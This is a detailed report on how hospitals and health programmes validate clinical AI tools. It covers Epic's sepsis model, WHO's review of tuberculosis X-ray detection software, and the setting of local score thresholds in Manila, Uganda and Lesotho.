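By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The second is clearly the better model, but Wong and colleagues did not set out to test whether it saves lives.

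### The case for testing at every site, repeatedly

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) use the Epic case to argue that each site should test any health AI model on its own patients before launch and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use.

Youssef and colleagues first argue that researchers often choose outside datasets based on what is available, not on who the model's future patients will be. Many models also use facts about how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order and when. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model that predicts readmission could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They add that a model's usefulness depends on what staff do with its output, which varies between teams and over time.

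A model can become less reliable over time, even at the same hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model rose sharply at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A hospital that had tested the model in 2019 would have needed to test it again within months.

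Under the proposal, a site would first run the model on its past records. It would then run the model in silent mode, recording the scores without showing them to anyone, and compare them with what happened to the patients. Next, it could tune the model on data from those patients and launch it. After launch, staff would keep measuring the model's performance and retrain it when performance declined, as technology companies routinely do with their own models.

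The two-page letter does not discuss the practical difficulties, which are considerable. One is that smaller hospitals may see too few cases. The Boston hospitals saw 1,049 cases of sepsis in eleven weeks. At the same rate, a hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would see 66 in a year, short of the usual minimum of 100, and could measure a sensitivity of 60% only to within about 12 percentage points. It would not notice a moderate decline until long after the decline began. Tuning needs even more data. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection of postoperative infections* found that updating a model with local data clearly helped at two academic hospitals, but warns that this takes many patient records and a lot of labour at each site.

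Hospitals can learn within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but a model that predicts death within a year can be checked only on patients it scored at least a year earlier. Frequent testing would therefore not reveal recent changes in that model's accuracy.

Once staff can see the scores, the model also starts to affect its own results. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert counts as false. An alert can also cause itself to be counted as correct, because Sepsis-3 cases in the four-system study depended partly on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version was launched, which is somewhat reassuring. Testing both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and could not turn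 them off. Silent testing therefore suits a first test much better than the recurring ones.

A site working alone also has nothing to compare its result with. Michigan's 0.82 for the second version looks good alone but worse beside Emory's 0.90, though the gap is less damning because Michigan's patients were harder to judge. Local tuning adds to the problem, because if every hospital runs a slightly different model, a test at one hospital is weaker evidence about the model at another.

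Local testing also repeats the same work at each hospital. One published audit covered two models that identify patients who may be near the end of life, one built by Epic and the other by Stanford. It took 115 person-hours, about three weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over eight to ten months. The main obstacles to doing such audits routinely were poor demographic data and difficulty getting access to data. If each of the 95 organisations using the second version of Epic's sepsis model spent as long testing it, one round would take about 11,000 hours in total. At American salaries, a large hospital could afford 115 hours of staff time once, but the expense would be harder to justify every year for every model.

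These objections apply more to the word "replaced" than to local testing. Michigan's 2021 study validated the model locally, but it also served as an external validation for other hospitals, which could learn from it because the researchers published it. A hospital deciding which of five products to try also needs results from elsewhere, because installing all five in silent mode would be impractical.

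### Which hospitals test their models

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that by 2025, 70% of American hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. About three-quarters of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their records system.

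Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a study of more than 2,400 hospitals surveyed in 2023. Of those that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test. Paige Nong, who led the study, pointed out that poorer and rural hospitals tend to buy models off the shelf, so the hospitals whose patients may differ most from the developer's are also less likely to test them.

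The figures have since improved. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of hospitals that used such models in 2024 tested all or most of them for accuracy and 56.9% for bias, and 58.1% kept evaluating them after launch. But the American Hospital Association's annual surveys show that nearly all the improvement came from hospitals that belong to a larger group.

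| Hospitals that tested all or most of their predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, hospitals in a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| For accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| For bias, hospitals in a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| For bias, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |

The small drop for independent hospitals may be due to chance, since few of them use predictive AI. The wider gap between them and hospitals in groups is less likely to be. A hospital group can have one team test a model for all its members, which would explain some of the gap.

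All these numbers probably overstate how well hospitals evaluate their models. The survey goes to chief executives, who pass it to whoever knows most about the hospital's technology, and that person decides what counts as an evaluation. A hospital that counted its alerts for a week could give the same answer as one that repeated Michigan's study.

Health Education England's *Local validation* reports interviews with staff in Britain's National Health Service, who agreed that blindly accepting a test from another setting is risky but questioned whether each site could keep up local testing and maintenance. They said clinicians might avoid tools that add to their workload and might not want to act as gatekeepers without specialist training. Some suggested giving the job to local specialists, such as clinical scientists, or to a central body. The interviews record opinions and do not measure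 what hospitals can manage, but the opinions fit the American survey, which comes from a country that spends far more on health care.

### A district hospital without electronic records

None of these studies took place in a hospital with paper records and no data team, so applying their findings to one is inference. Such a hospital could not run Epic's model, because the model needs vital signs, orders and laboratory results in electronic form. The hospital could use a tool that collects its own input, such as X-ray software or a risk score that a nurse enters on a phone.

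The hospital could also learn something about that tool by recording results in a notebook. Suppose staff follow up the first 100 patients whom the tool flags, and a confirmatory test finds the disease in 12. The true share of correct flags is then probably between 6% and 20%. That range is narrow enough to estimate how many confirmatory tests the hospital would have to pay for, and to justify dropping a tool whose flags are nearly worthless. Staff could do most of this during ordinary care if the confirmatory test is available.

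The notebook would not show how many ill patients the tool had missed. To find out, staff would have to give the confirmatory test to patients the tool had not flagged, almost all of whom would be healthy. A district hospital is unlikely to have the money for that, or enough cases for a precise estimate. A teaching hospital or health ministry could do it for several districts together, much as an American hospital group can for its members, and could then see in which kinds of hospital the tool works poorly. The districts would need to run the same version of the tool, agree on what counts as a case, and put off local tuning until the shared test was finished.

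## Central testing of tuberculosis X-ray software

For tuberculosis, health ministries already have a shared test that a district hospital could not run alone. International bodies keep archives of chest X-rays from people with known laboratory results and run many companies' software on the same images.

CAD software scores each X-ray, usually from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. People whose X-rays score above the health programme's threshold give a sputum sample. A laboratory then makes the diagnosis with Xpert, an automated test for the bacterium's genetic material, or with culture, which grows the bacterium from the sample.

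Health services missed about 3.1 million of the 10.6 million people who developed tuberculosis in 2022 (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024, *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*). Chest X-rays find more cases than questions about symptoms do, often before the patient feels ill (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025, *Scanned*). But some places have only one radiologist per million people to read the X-rays, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026), which announced a price deal with two software vendors. Programmes had been paying $7,000 to $12,000 a year for each X-ray machine that used the software. Public and non-profit buyers in 138 low- and middle-income countries can now pay $2,500 to $2,850.

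The products come from India, China, South Korea, the Netherlands, South Africa and elsewhere, so exports from rich countries to poor ones are only part of this market. A ministry in East Africa, for example, might be choosing between Indian and Dutch software.

### How WHO approved six products

WHO first recommended computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2021. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its expert panel considered the three products that had a European safety mark by January 2020: CAD4TB version 6 from the Netherlands, qXR version 2 from India and Lunit Insight CXR from South Korea. WHO accepted only independent evaluations on X-rays that developers could not use for training or testing, and hid the brand names from the panel.

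The evaluators set each product's threshold to catch 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases, then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. The studies' methods varied too much for WHO to pool the results, but the specificity ranges for software and humans overlapped substantially. The panel concluded that the two differed little. It also noted that in many clinics the person reading the X-ray has no training in radiology, so the comparison may have made the software look less useful than it is.

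As a result, WHO (2021) conditionally recommended that programmes may use CAD in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The recommendation also covered any other brand that proved no worse than the original three in an external validation, so someone had to run those validations.

In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for a new review. FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva, tested the products on its own platform. FIND used German government money to build a library of almost 20,000 chest X-rays from five WHO regions (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024, *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis*). It does not share the images with developers because it wants to reuse them to test new products and versions (Kik, Gelaw and colleagues, 2022, *Diagnostic accuracy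 of chest X-ray interpretation for tuberculosis*).

WHO's technical advisers reviewed FIND's results in January 2025. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO announced in June that six products met its standards for people aged 15 and over. They include CAD4TB and Genki, which is made by the Indian company DeepTek. WHO's full policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), consists mostly of FIND's report, which gives separate results for screening in the community and in health facilities. The distinction matters because fewer than 5% of people screened in the community typically have tuberculosis, often at an earlier stage, compared with usually 10% to 20% of patients who come to a clinic with symptoms. DeepTek (2025) advertises that Genki met the standard in both settings.

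WHO also has a process called prequalification, in which it examines a manufacturer's evidence and quality controls before listing a product. In a draft specification for CAD, WHO (2024) limits prequalification to software that can read digital X-rays in place of a human reader. Manufacturers must show that their software detects tuberculosis reliably. They do not have to show that it helps patients, which WHO leaves to health ministries and programme managers to assess.

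The draft dates from February 2024, and WHO does not appear to have published a final version. Once prequalification exists for a type of product, the products WHO has recommended must complete it within two years to remain eligible for WHO procurement. The six approved products may therefore face a second check.

### Twelve products on 774 South Africans

Qin's group made the most detailed public comparison of tuberculosis X-ray software for a country with high rates of both tuberculosis and HIV, running most of it from the Stop TB Partnership in Geneva. The X-rays came from South Africa's national tuberculosis survey, which screened 35,191 people between 2017 and 2019. People with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray were asked for sputum. The researchers used X-rays from 258 people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and 516 randomly chosen people whose tests had not confirmed it.

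The researchers invited 13 companies to take part. Three South Korean companies (JLK, RadiSen and VUNO) declined. The makers of two other products asked to join, which brought the total to 12. The researchers ran all the software on servers they controlled, without sending any test data to the developers. The developers saw only four X-rays, to check that their products could open the files, and the researchers left those four out of the test.

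The table shows each product at the threshold that came closest to detecting 90% of cases. RADIFY's closest threshold detected 83%. The last column applies the products' error rates to 9,000 people, 2% of whom have tuberculosis, the same population Qin and colleagues used in their modelling.

| Product | Country | AUROC | Threshold | Specificity | Laboratory tests per 9,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
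| Lunit | South Korea | 0.902 | 0.07 | 67.7% | 3,000 |
| Nexus | South Africa | 0.897 | 0.48 | 67.1% | 3,100 |
| qXR | India | 0.878 | 0.18 | 62.3% | 3,500 |
| JF CXR-2 | China | 0.865 | 0.23 | 62.7% | 3,500 |
| Xvision | Romania | 0.861 | 0.11 | 58.6% | 3,800 |
| ChestEye | Lithuania | 0.84–0.86 | 0.08 | 61.3% | 3,600 |
| InferRead | China | 0.84–0.86 | 0.26 | 54.9% | 4,100 |
| CAD4TB | Netherlands | 0.84–0.86 | 3 out of 100 | 55.7% | 4,100 |
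| Genki | India | 0.84–0.86 | 0.02 | 54.5% | 4,200 |
| TiSepX-TB | South Korea | below 0.80 | 0.18 | 48.0% | 4,700 |
| XrayAME | Belgium | below 0.80 | 0.02 | 36.9% | 5,700 |
| RADIFY | South Africa | below 0.80 | 0.02 | 32.5% | 6,100 |

RADIFY would send about 3,100 more people for a laboratory test than Lunit and still miss more cases. If one X-ray machine screened these 9,000 people in a year, the extra tests, even at a dollar each, would cost more than the new annual licence fee. A ministry that chose the cheapest licence without seeing such a comparison could easily lose money.

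RADIFY is also a South African product. The other South African entry, Nexus, did almost as well as Lunit, but it uses a model from Google Research. A company's home country was therefore a poor guide to how its software would perform on South Africans.

WHO's older target for this kind of test was 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Lunit came within half a percentage point of it, and Nexus was close. WHO published new targets for screening tests in 2025. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening in Chest X-Ray Images* (Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand, 2025) lists a minimum specificity of 60% for one type of test and 80% for another, both at 90% sensitivity. In South Africa, about five of the 12 products would meet the 60% minimum and none would meet the 80% minimum, so a ministry needs to know which target a vendor means.

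### Older people, past tuberculosis and HIV

All the products except RADIFY did worse in people aged 55 and over than in those under 35. Several also did worse in people who had previously had tuberculosis, probably because the disease scars the lungs. At thresholds that caught 90% of cases in each group, qXR's specificity was 66% in people with no history of tuberculosis and 33% in people with a history of it.

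The products generally had lower AUROCs in people with HIV. None of the differences was statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance because only 65 people in the sample had both HIV and confirmed tuberculosis, and the researchers used a strict significance threshold to account for comparing 12 products. By a standard approximation, the study could reliably detect only drops in AUROC of about 0.11 or more. It would probably have missed a drop from 0.88 to 0.80, which would matter to a clinic.

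The survey did not collect sputum from people who had no symptoms and whose X-rays looked clear to its doctors, so the test excluded them. Qin and colleagues think this made both sensitivity and specificity look better than they are. That is convincing for sensitivity, because the missing cases would be hard to see on an X-ray. But it seems more likely to have made specificity look worse. The survey's doctors had marked 61% of the X-rays from people without confirmed tuberculosis as suggestive of the disease, and healthy people with clear X-rays would have been much easier for the software to classify correctly.

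### The same version in Thailand

Thailand's tuberculosis division asked the Royal College to test version 7 of CAD4TB, the version used in the South African study, on 1,012 Thai X-rays. The software's AUROC was 0.977. At a threshold of 53, it caught about 90% of cases with a specificity of 94%. In South Africa, the same version needed a threshold of 3 to catch about 90% of cases, and its specificity was 56%.

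Much of this gap probably comes from how the two tests defined a case. In Thailand, three radiologists read each X-ray and the majority view counted as correct. A person with tuberculosis in their sputum but nothing visible on the X-ray would count as healthy, and the software would be marked correct for calling the X-ray normal. In South Africa, 18 of the 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis had X-rays that the survey's doctors had called normal. The Thai test also excluded people known to have HIV and took most of its images from hospitals, where disease may be more advanced. The Thai result shows that the software agrees with Thai radiologists, which is useful if the aim is to replace them, but it doesn't estimate how many infections a screening programme would find.

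The population also matters when the reference standard is a laboratory test. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which version 7 of CAD4TB caught 90% of cases at a threshold of 50. In South Africa, that threshold would have caught 64%. In another evaluation, mostly of people over 55 and with almost no one who had HIV, three products each caught more than 95% of cases at their chosen thresholds. In South Africa, those thresholds would have caught 66%, 76% and 83%. Some manufacturers recommend using the midpoint of the scale, but at that midpoint, 0.5, Nexus caught 89% of South African cases while ChestEye and XrayAME each caught fewer than half.

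A central test can help a ministry choose a product, but the ministry still has to set the threshold using data from its own patients.

### When the vendor releases a new version

WHO's panel reviewed version 6 of CAD4TB and version 2 of qXR. By the time Qin's group ran its test, the companies were selling versions 7 and 3. The researchers approached most of the companies in 2021, so some of the versions they tested were probably out of date when they published in July 2024. Nexus joined only in December 2023, which may have given it an advantage over products that were two years older.

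Tests of an older version of the software can underrate a newer one. Earlier evaluations of CAD4TB found that it did significantly worse in people with HIV. Qin and colleagues saw a weaker version of this pattern and suggest that improvements to the software could explain the change. Their study included few people with HIV, so this is only a possibility.

The greater danger for a programme is that an update changes the scores. Qin and colleagues found that the threshold needed for a given result differed between versions of the same product. If a new version gives most patients lower scores, a programme that keeps its old threshold will refer fewer people and miss more cases, even if the new version has a better AUROC. The discounted licences include software updates, so a programme could end up using a version that neither WHO nor anyone in the country has tested.

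In its draft specification, WHO asks manufacturers to list every software version mentioned in their evidence, what changed and which studies used it. If a study used an older version, the manufacturer has to justify why the results still apply. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review with a co-author at WHO, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues want programmes to record the version they use and check it again after any substantial update. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) notes that WHO's 2025 statement calls for separate evaluation of each product as versions change.

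A central archive is well suited to testing new versions of the software. Running a new version on stored X-rays takes computer time but no new patients, and the results can be compared directly with those of the old version. A company that submits many versions might learn what scores well on the archive. Keeping the images secret limits this risk, and adding new images from time to time would limit it further.

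A programme could also check an update itself before accepting it, by running the new version on last month's X-rays and comparing the share of people each version scores above the threshold. If the old version flagged 30% and the new one flags 20%, the threshold needs to be reviewed. This check requires no laboratory results, but it cannot show which version is more accurate.

### Why a central test was possible

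Every product in this market checks X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, so one archive can be used to test them all. Tuberculosis also has a laboratory reference standard that is much firmer than any definition of sepsis, because it does not depend on when a doctor became suspicious or how a hospital fills in its bills. The standard is still imperfect, since 69 of the 258 South African cases rested on the Xpert result without a positive culture.

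The X-rays already existed too, because governments and researchers had collected them for other purposes. Reusing them saved a great deal of work. South Africa's survey screened more than 35,000 people but still gave Qin and colleagues fewer than the 291 cases they would have needed to compare 12 products properly. They warn that products with similar scores may differ in ways their study was too small to detect.

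Finally, a few large organisations influence what many countries buy, so a company that wants to sell to donor-funded programmes has good reason to enter WHO's review. The price deal covers two products that passed it. A vendor of sepsis software in the United States sells to each hospital group separately and has no comparable reason to submit to an outside test.

### Gaps in the system

Developers can still choose whether to submit their software for testing. The three companies that declined Qin's invitation may have had harmless reasons, but buyers have no test results for their products and cannot assume average performance. When the Stop TB Partnership surveyed 27 developers for a public guide to CAD products, only 11 completed the survey. Donors could get much of this missing information by refusing to pay for untested software.

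WHO does not yet recommend CAD for children under 15, and the South African survey did not include them. DeepTek nevertheless advertises that its software can read X-rays of children aged four and over. The new purchasing agreements allow a product to be used in any age group for which it gains regulatory approval, so programmes could start using CAD to screen children before a central test has covered them.

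Results from one country's survey may also not hold elsewhere. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* covered seven CAD products and 3,901 adults in seven countries, including India, Uganda and Vietnam. All the adults had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks, so the study is a better guide for clinics than for vans that screen whole villages.

Scott (2025) evaluated CAD in community screening, where it missed the target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and did worse in some subgroups. Using it to decide who got an Xpert test cut the cost of each case found and treated from $4,698 to between $2,207 and $3,745, but found fewer cases than giving everyone the test. A programme that can afford to test everyone would do better without the software, while one with a fixed budget might find more cases by using it and spending the savings on screening more people.

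## Setting a tuberculosis threshold locally in Manila

WHO's approval of a tuberculosis product leaves the choice of threshold to each programme. Version 7 of CAD4TB needed a threshold of 3 out of 100 to catch about 90% of cases in South Africa. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues, 2024), which used X-rays from 17,070 people in a national survey, found that it needed 13 to do the same in neighbouring Lesotho. In Manila, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) settled on 32 after several months of adjustments.

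The right threshold depends partly on how advanced patients' disease is and how many have scarred lungs. It also depends on how many have HIV, which makes lung cavities less common and tuberculosis harder to see on an X-ray.

### What a full local study requires

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) is a toolkit for programmes that have already decided to use CAD. In its main design, a programme recruits people like those it plans to screen. Everyone gets an X-ray, a CAD score and a sputum test, whatever their score or symptoms. An online tool then calculates the sensitivity, specificity and testing cost at every possible threshold.

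Suppose a programme wants to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. Only people with tuberculosis count towards sensitivity, so the calculation gives a number of confirmed cases:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.

In this formula, 0.9 × 0.1 is the variance of a yes-or-no result that is "yes" 90% of the time, 0.05 is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If 2% of people have tuberculosis, the programme has to test about 6,900 people to find 138 cases. The formula assumes the threshold was fixed in advance. If the programme chooses its threshold from the same data, its estimate will be slightly too high.

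The table uses WHO's assumed price of $13 per Xpert test. The last column assumes 20 working days a month and 30 tests a day, the limit for CAD referrals in Manila.

| Share of people with tuberculosis | People to test | Cost of tests | Months of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $359,000 | 46 |
| 2% | 6,900 | $90,000 | 12 |
| 5% | 2,760 | $36,000 | 5 |
| 10% | 1,380 | $18,000 | 2 |
| 20% | 690 | $9,000 | 1 |

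A clinic that sees many patients with coughs could set its threshold in a month or two, but a van that screens whole neighbourhoods might need a year or more.

Measuring sensitivity in a subgroup requires testing even more people. In a Zambian study described in *Beyond overall accuracy*, the same threshold caught 90% of tuberculosis cases in people without HIV and 82% in people with it. If people with HIV make up a quarter of cases, a programme needs 552 cases to include 138 in people with HIV. At 2% prevalence, it would have to test about 27,600 people to find that many.

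WHO also offers a cheaper design, in which a programme uses 138 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 138 without, some or all drawn from existing records. WHO warns that such a sample may not resemble the people the programme will screen. If the cases come from a clinic, for example, they will probably be sicker and have higher scores, so a threshold that catches 90% of them could miss many milder cases in the community.

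Whichever design a programme uses to set its threshold, the threshold can go out of date. *Beyond overall accuracy* describes an update to Lunit's software that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 46% to 23%. In *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software*, Creswell, Vo and colleagues (2023), several of whom had introduced CAD in countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Vietnam, call studies like WHO's impractical. They say the studies take too much time and money, and that programmes would have to repeat them whenever the population or the software changed.

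Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology* describes some less demanding options. A programme can start with a rough threshold and refine it through planned rounds of sampling, or adjust it when something looks wrong, such as too many negative sputum tests. It can also choose a threshold and never change it, though the guide generally advises against this.

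### Matching the radiologists

Tondo is a crowded district of Manila with about 654,000 people, a third of them in extreme poverty. In May 2022, MSF began taking a truck with a digital X-ray machine there, usually three times a week, to screen people aged 15 and over. At first, radiologists read the X-rays on site and referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test.

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how MSF then introduced CAD4TB. The team ran the software on the 641 earlier X-rays and ranked the scores from highest to lowest. The 224th score was 27.03, so a threshold of about 27 would have referred the same share of people as the radiologists had. The team chose 25 to reduce the risk of missing cases at the start.

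The laboratory could handle 30 CAD referrals a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of those screened. In the first two weeks, it referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%), and the team raised the threshold to 28. This was weak evidence for raising the threshold, because with 88 people the true referral rate could have been from about 28% to 48%.

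After nearly eight months, the team looked at the test results by score. Among people who scored 28 to 31, 7 of 473 sputum samples were positive (1.5%), compared with 12 of 347 (3.5%) among those who scored 32 to 35. By a slightly different count in the same paper, a threshold of 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 known cases. The team adopted that threshold in July 2023.

| Threshold | 25 | 28 | 32 |
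|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 88 | 7,994 | 5,658 |
| Referred because of their score | 33 (37.5%) | 2,608 (32.6%) | 1,396 (24.7%) |
| Tested | 32 | 2,585 | 1,377 |
| Positive tests | 2 (6.2%) | 392 (15.2%) | 239 (17.4%) |
| Positive tests as a share of people screened | 2.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

These tests found 633 people with tuberculosis. Carnimeo and colleagues report 14,739 people screened and an overall yield of 4.3%, but the three columns add up to 13,740 people, which would make the yield 4.6%.

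The yield fell by about a seventh after the final change, but the team's estimate of seven missed cases in 340 implies a fall of only 2%. Chance could explain much of the gap, and the people screened in the two periods may have differed because the truck moved between neighbourhoods. The yields alone therefore can't show which threshold was better.

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 helped the laboratory keep up. The truck screened about 1,500 people a month at the higher threshold, up from about 1,000, but the number of referrals rose only slightly.

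The strongest evidence is against a threshold of 60, which Carnimeo and colleagues describe as the manufacturer's recommendation. It would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. (Their discussion section gives 15.5%, apparently because it counts only the cases missed by raising the threshold from 50 to 60.) All 88 people tested positive, so any cases the project failed to find could only make a threshold of 60 look worse. Vanobberghen and colleagues report that the company advises users to set the threshold locally, which was clearly good advice in Tondo.

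### The cases nobody could count

MSF asked people with symptoms for sputum regardless of their score. It did not normally test people without symptoms who scored below the threshold, so it had no way of knowing whether any of them had tuberculosis.

People who have tuberculosis without symptoms may not be rare. In the Philippines' 2016 national survey, 26% of people found to have tuberculosis had no symptoms. Among 99 confirmed cases in rural South Africa, 79% had no symptoms, according to *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (2021). A radiologist had judged the X-rays of 19 of those 99 people to be normal.

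Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising the threshold cannot increase sensitivity within the same group of patients, so either the two figures come from different groups or one is wrong. Neither figure includes the untested cases.

At a threshold of 28, the software did not refer about 5,390 people. If one in 1,000 of them would have tested positive, the software caught about 99% of the cases Xpert could detect. If one in 100 would have tested positive, it caught only about 88%. The project's data cannot rule out either rate.

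A much larger study in Uganda had the same problem. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people around Kampala using qXR. For most of the study, they asked for sputum from everyone who scored at least 0.1, whether or not they had symptoms. But 83% scored below 0.1, so the researchers had to assume how many of them had tuberculosis.

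| Assumed share of low scorers with tuberculosis | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 79% |
| 0.3% | 0.83 | 66% |

A difference of two people per 1,000 in an untested group changed the estimated sensitivity by more than 13 percentage points. Sung and colleagues preferred the lower figure because a separate Ugandan study, which had tested everyone, supported it, but few programmes have such a study.

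The Lesotho results are more reassuring. Vanobberghen and colleagues tried six ways of handling people without a test result. At a threshold of 13, sensitivity was 90.1% when they counted everyone untested as healthy, and 89.7% when they used a statistical model to fill in the missing results of people who should have been tested. Both methods assumed that people with no symptoms and a normal X-ray were healthy. Survey staff happened to test 128 of these people and found no tuberculosis, but with so few tests the true rate could have been as high as about 2%.

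Lesotho also had a better way of catching the software's mistakes. Clinicians there read the X-rays, with instructions to flag anything doubtful, and their readings helped determine who gave sputum, so a case with a low CAD score could still be found. In Manila, the CAD score determined who was tested among people without symptoms, except when a radiologist occasionally overruled it.

Matching the radiologists' referral rate doesn't solve this. Two readers can each refer 35% of people but choose different ones, and Carnimeo and colleagues do not report how many of the 224 people the radiologists referred were also among the software's top 224. The method shows that the programme could cope with the number of referrals, but gives only weak evidence about how many cases the software missed.

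Even people who gave sputum may have had tuberculosis that the test missed. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, a study of people living with tuberculosis patients, one routine Xpert test found only 7 of the 23 existing cases. More intensive testing found the other 16. The numbers are small and the participants were at unusually high risk, but these findings are a reason not to treat a single negative Xpert result as proof that someone does not have tuberculosis.

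### Was a full study feasible?

Carnimeo and colleagues accept that WHO's method is the most rigorous available, but argue that many screening programmes lack the time, money and research staff to use it, and that a threshold has to suit the local laboratory as well as the patients. People in Tondo move often, so if results take too long, some patients will leave before anyone can treat them.

The number of tests was probably not the main obstacle to a full study in Tondo. With tuberculosis in about 4.6% of the people screened, a full study would have needed about 3,000 tests, and the project ran 3,994. But a full study would have tested people with both high and low scores and found about 138 cases. At the project's success rate, 3,000 tests on people above the threshold would find about 475. Where tests are scarce, diagnosing more than 300 fewer people with the same number of tests is a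 good reason not to run a full study.

That objection is much weaker against testing a small random sample of people with low scores, as *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends. Suppose MSF had tested 500 randomly chosen people who had no symptoms and scored below 28. If none had tested positive, the true rate in that group would probably be below 0.6%, and the threshold would have caught at least about 92% of detectable cases. The 500 tests would have cost $6,500 at WHO's price and increased the project's total by an eighth. If several people had tested positive, the team would have known that 28 was too high before raising the threshold to 32.

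The Manila method helped staff trust the software. The researchers interviewed ten health workers and five other people involved in the project or the national tuberculosis programme. One staff member's confidence was only 70 out of 100 because the software sometimes cleared X-rays on which staff could see something suspicious. Confidence grew as staff saw the project's results and learned that they could change the threshold. The interviews ended in April 2023, so they don't cover how staff felt about the move to 32.

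### One threshold or four

Sung and colleagues also tested whether separate thresholds by age and sex would find more cases than a single threshold. In their Ugandan data, tuberculosis was about four times as common in men as in women, and older people were more likely than younger people to have abnormal X-rays for reasons other than tuberculosis. The same score could therefore correspond to quite different risks depending on a person's age and sex.

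For each group, the researchers found the score at which about 2% of people would test positive, so finding one case would take about 50 tests. They then compared these four thresholds with a single threshold that had the same overall specificity. They repeated the comparison at 1%, or about 100 tests per case.

| | 2% expected to test positive | 1% expected to test positive |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
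| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Single threshold with the same specificity | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Sensitivity with four thresholds | 76.9% | 85.1% |
| Sensitivity with one threshold | 75.0% | 83.5% |

The four thresholds would find about two more cases in every 100 without sending more healthy people for tests. The difference was barely statistically significant in the first comparison (p = 0.046) and not significant in the second (p = 0.18). It may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same people. *Beyond overall accuracy* calls the gain operationally small, which seems right for a programme that hasn't yet measured how many cases it misses below its main threshold.

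Separate thresholds also change who bears the risk of a missed case. Under the single threshold of 0.65, a 50-year-old woman with a score of 0.7 would get a sputum test and a 30-year-old man with a score of 0.5 would not. Under the four-threshold system, the man would get the test and the woman would not. This is an efficient use of tests, but a programme should be able to explain to the woman why she wasn't tested.

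A separate threshold for people with HIV would be harder to use. Sung and colleagues did not know the HIV status of 45% of the people they screened, and the Manila team had no reliable HIV data. *Beyond overall accuracy* argues that a low CAD score should never delay a test that someone with HIV needs for other reasons. This rule would protect patients who know their status without a programme having to calculate another threshold.

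### What the local work cost

The Manila project depended on resources that a city health department may not have. An MSF radiologist and a radiographer travelled to the Netherlands for training at the software company's headquarters, then spent three weeks in Tondo teaching local staff. The project bought two extra machines to run Xpert tests and recruited two laboratory technicians. It also had radiologists whose referral rate the software could match, a database, and researchers from Epicentre, MSF's research centre in Paris.

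MSF paid for the study from its own investment fund, as Carnimeo and colleagues disclose, and two MSF staff helped design and analyse it. An outside charity therefore supplied much of the expertise and evaluated its own method. Ranking old X-rays and counting referrals is the simple part, and would be much easier for a health department to repeat on its own.

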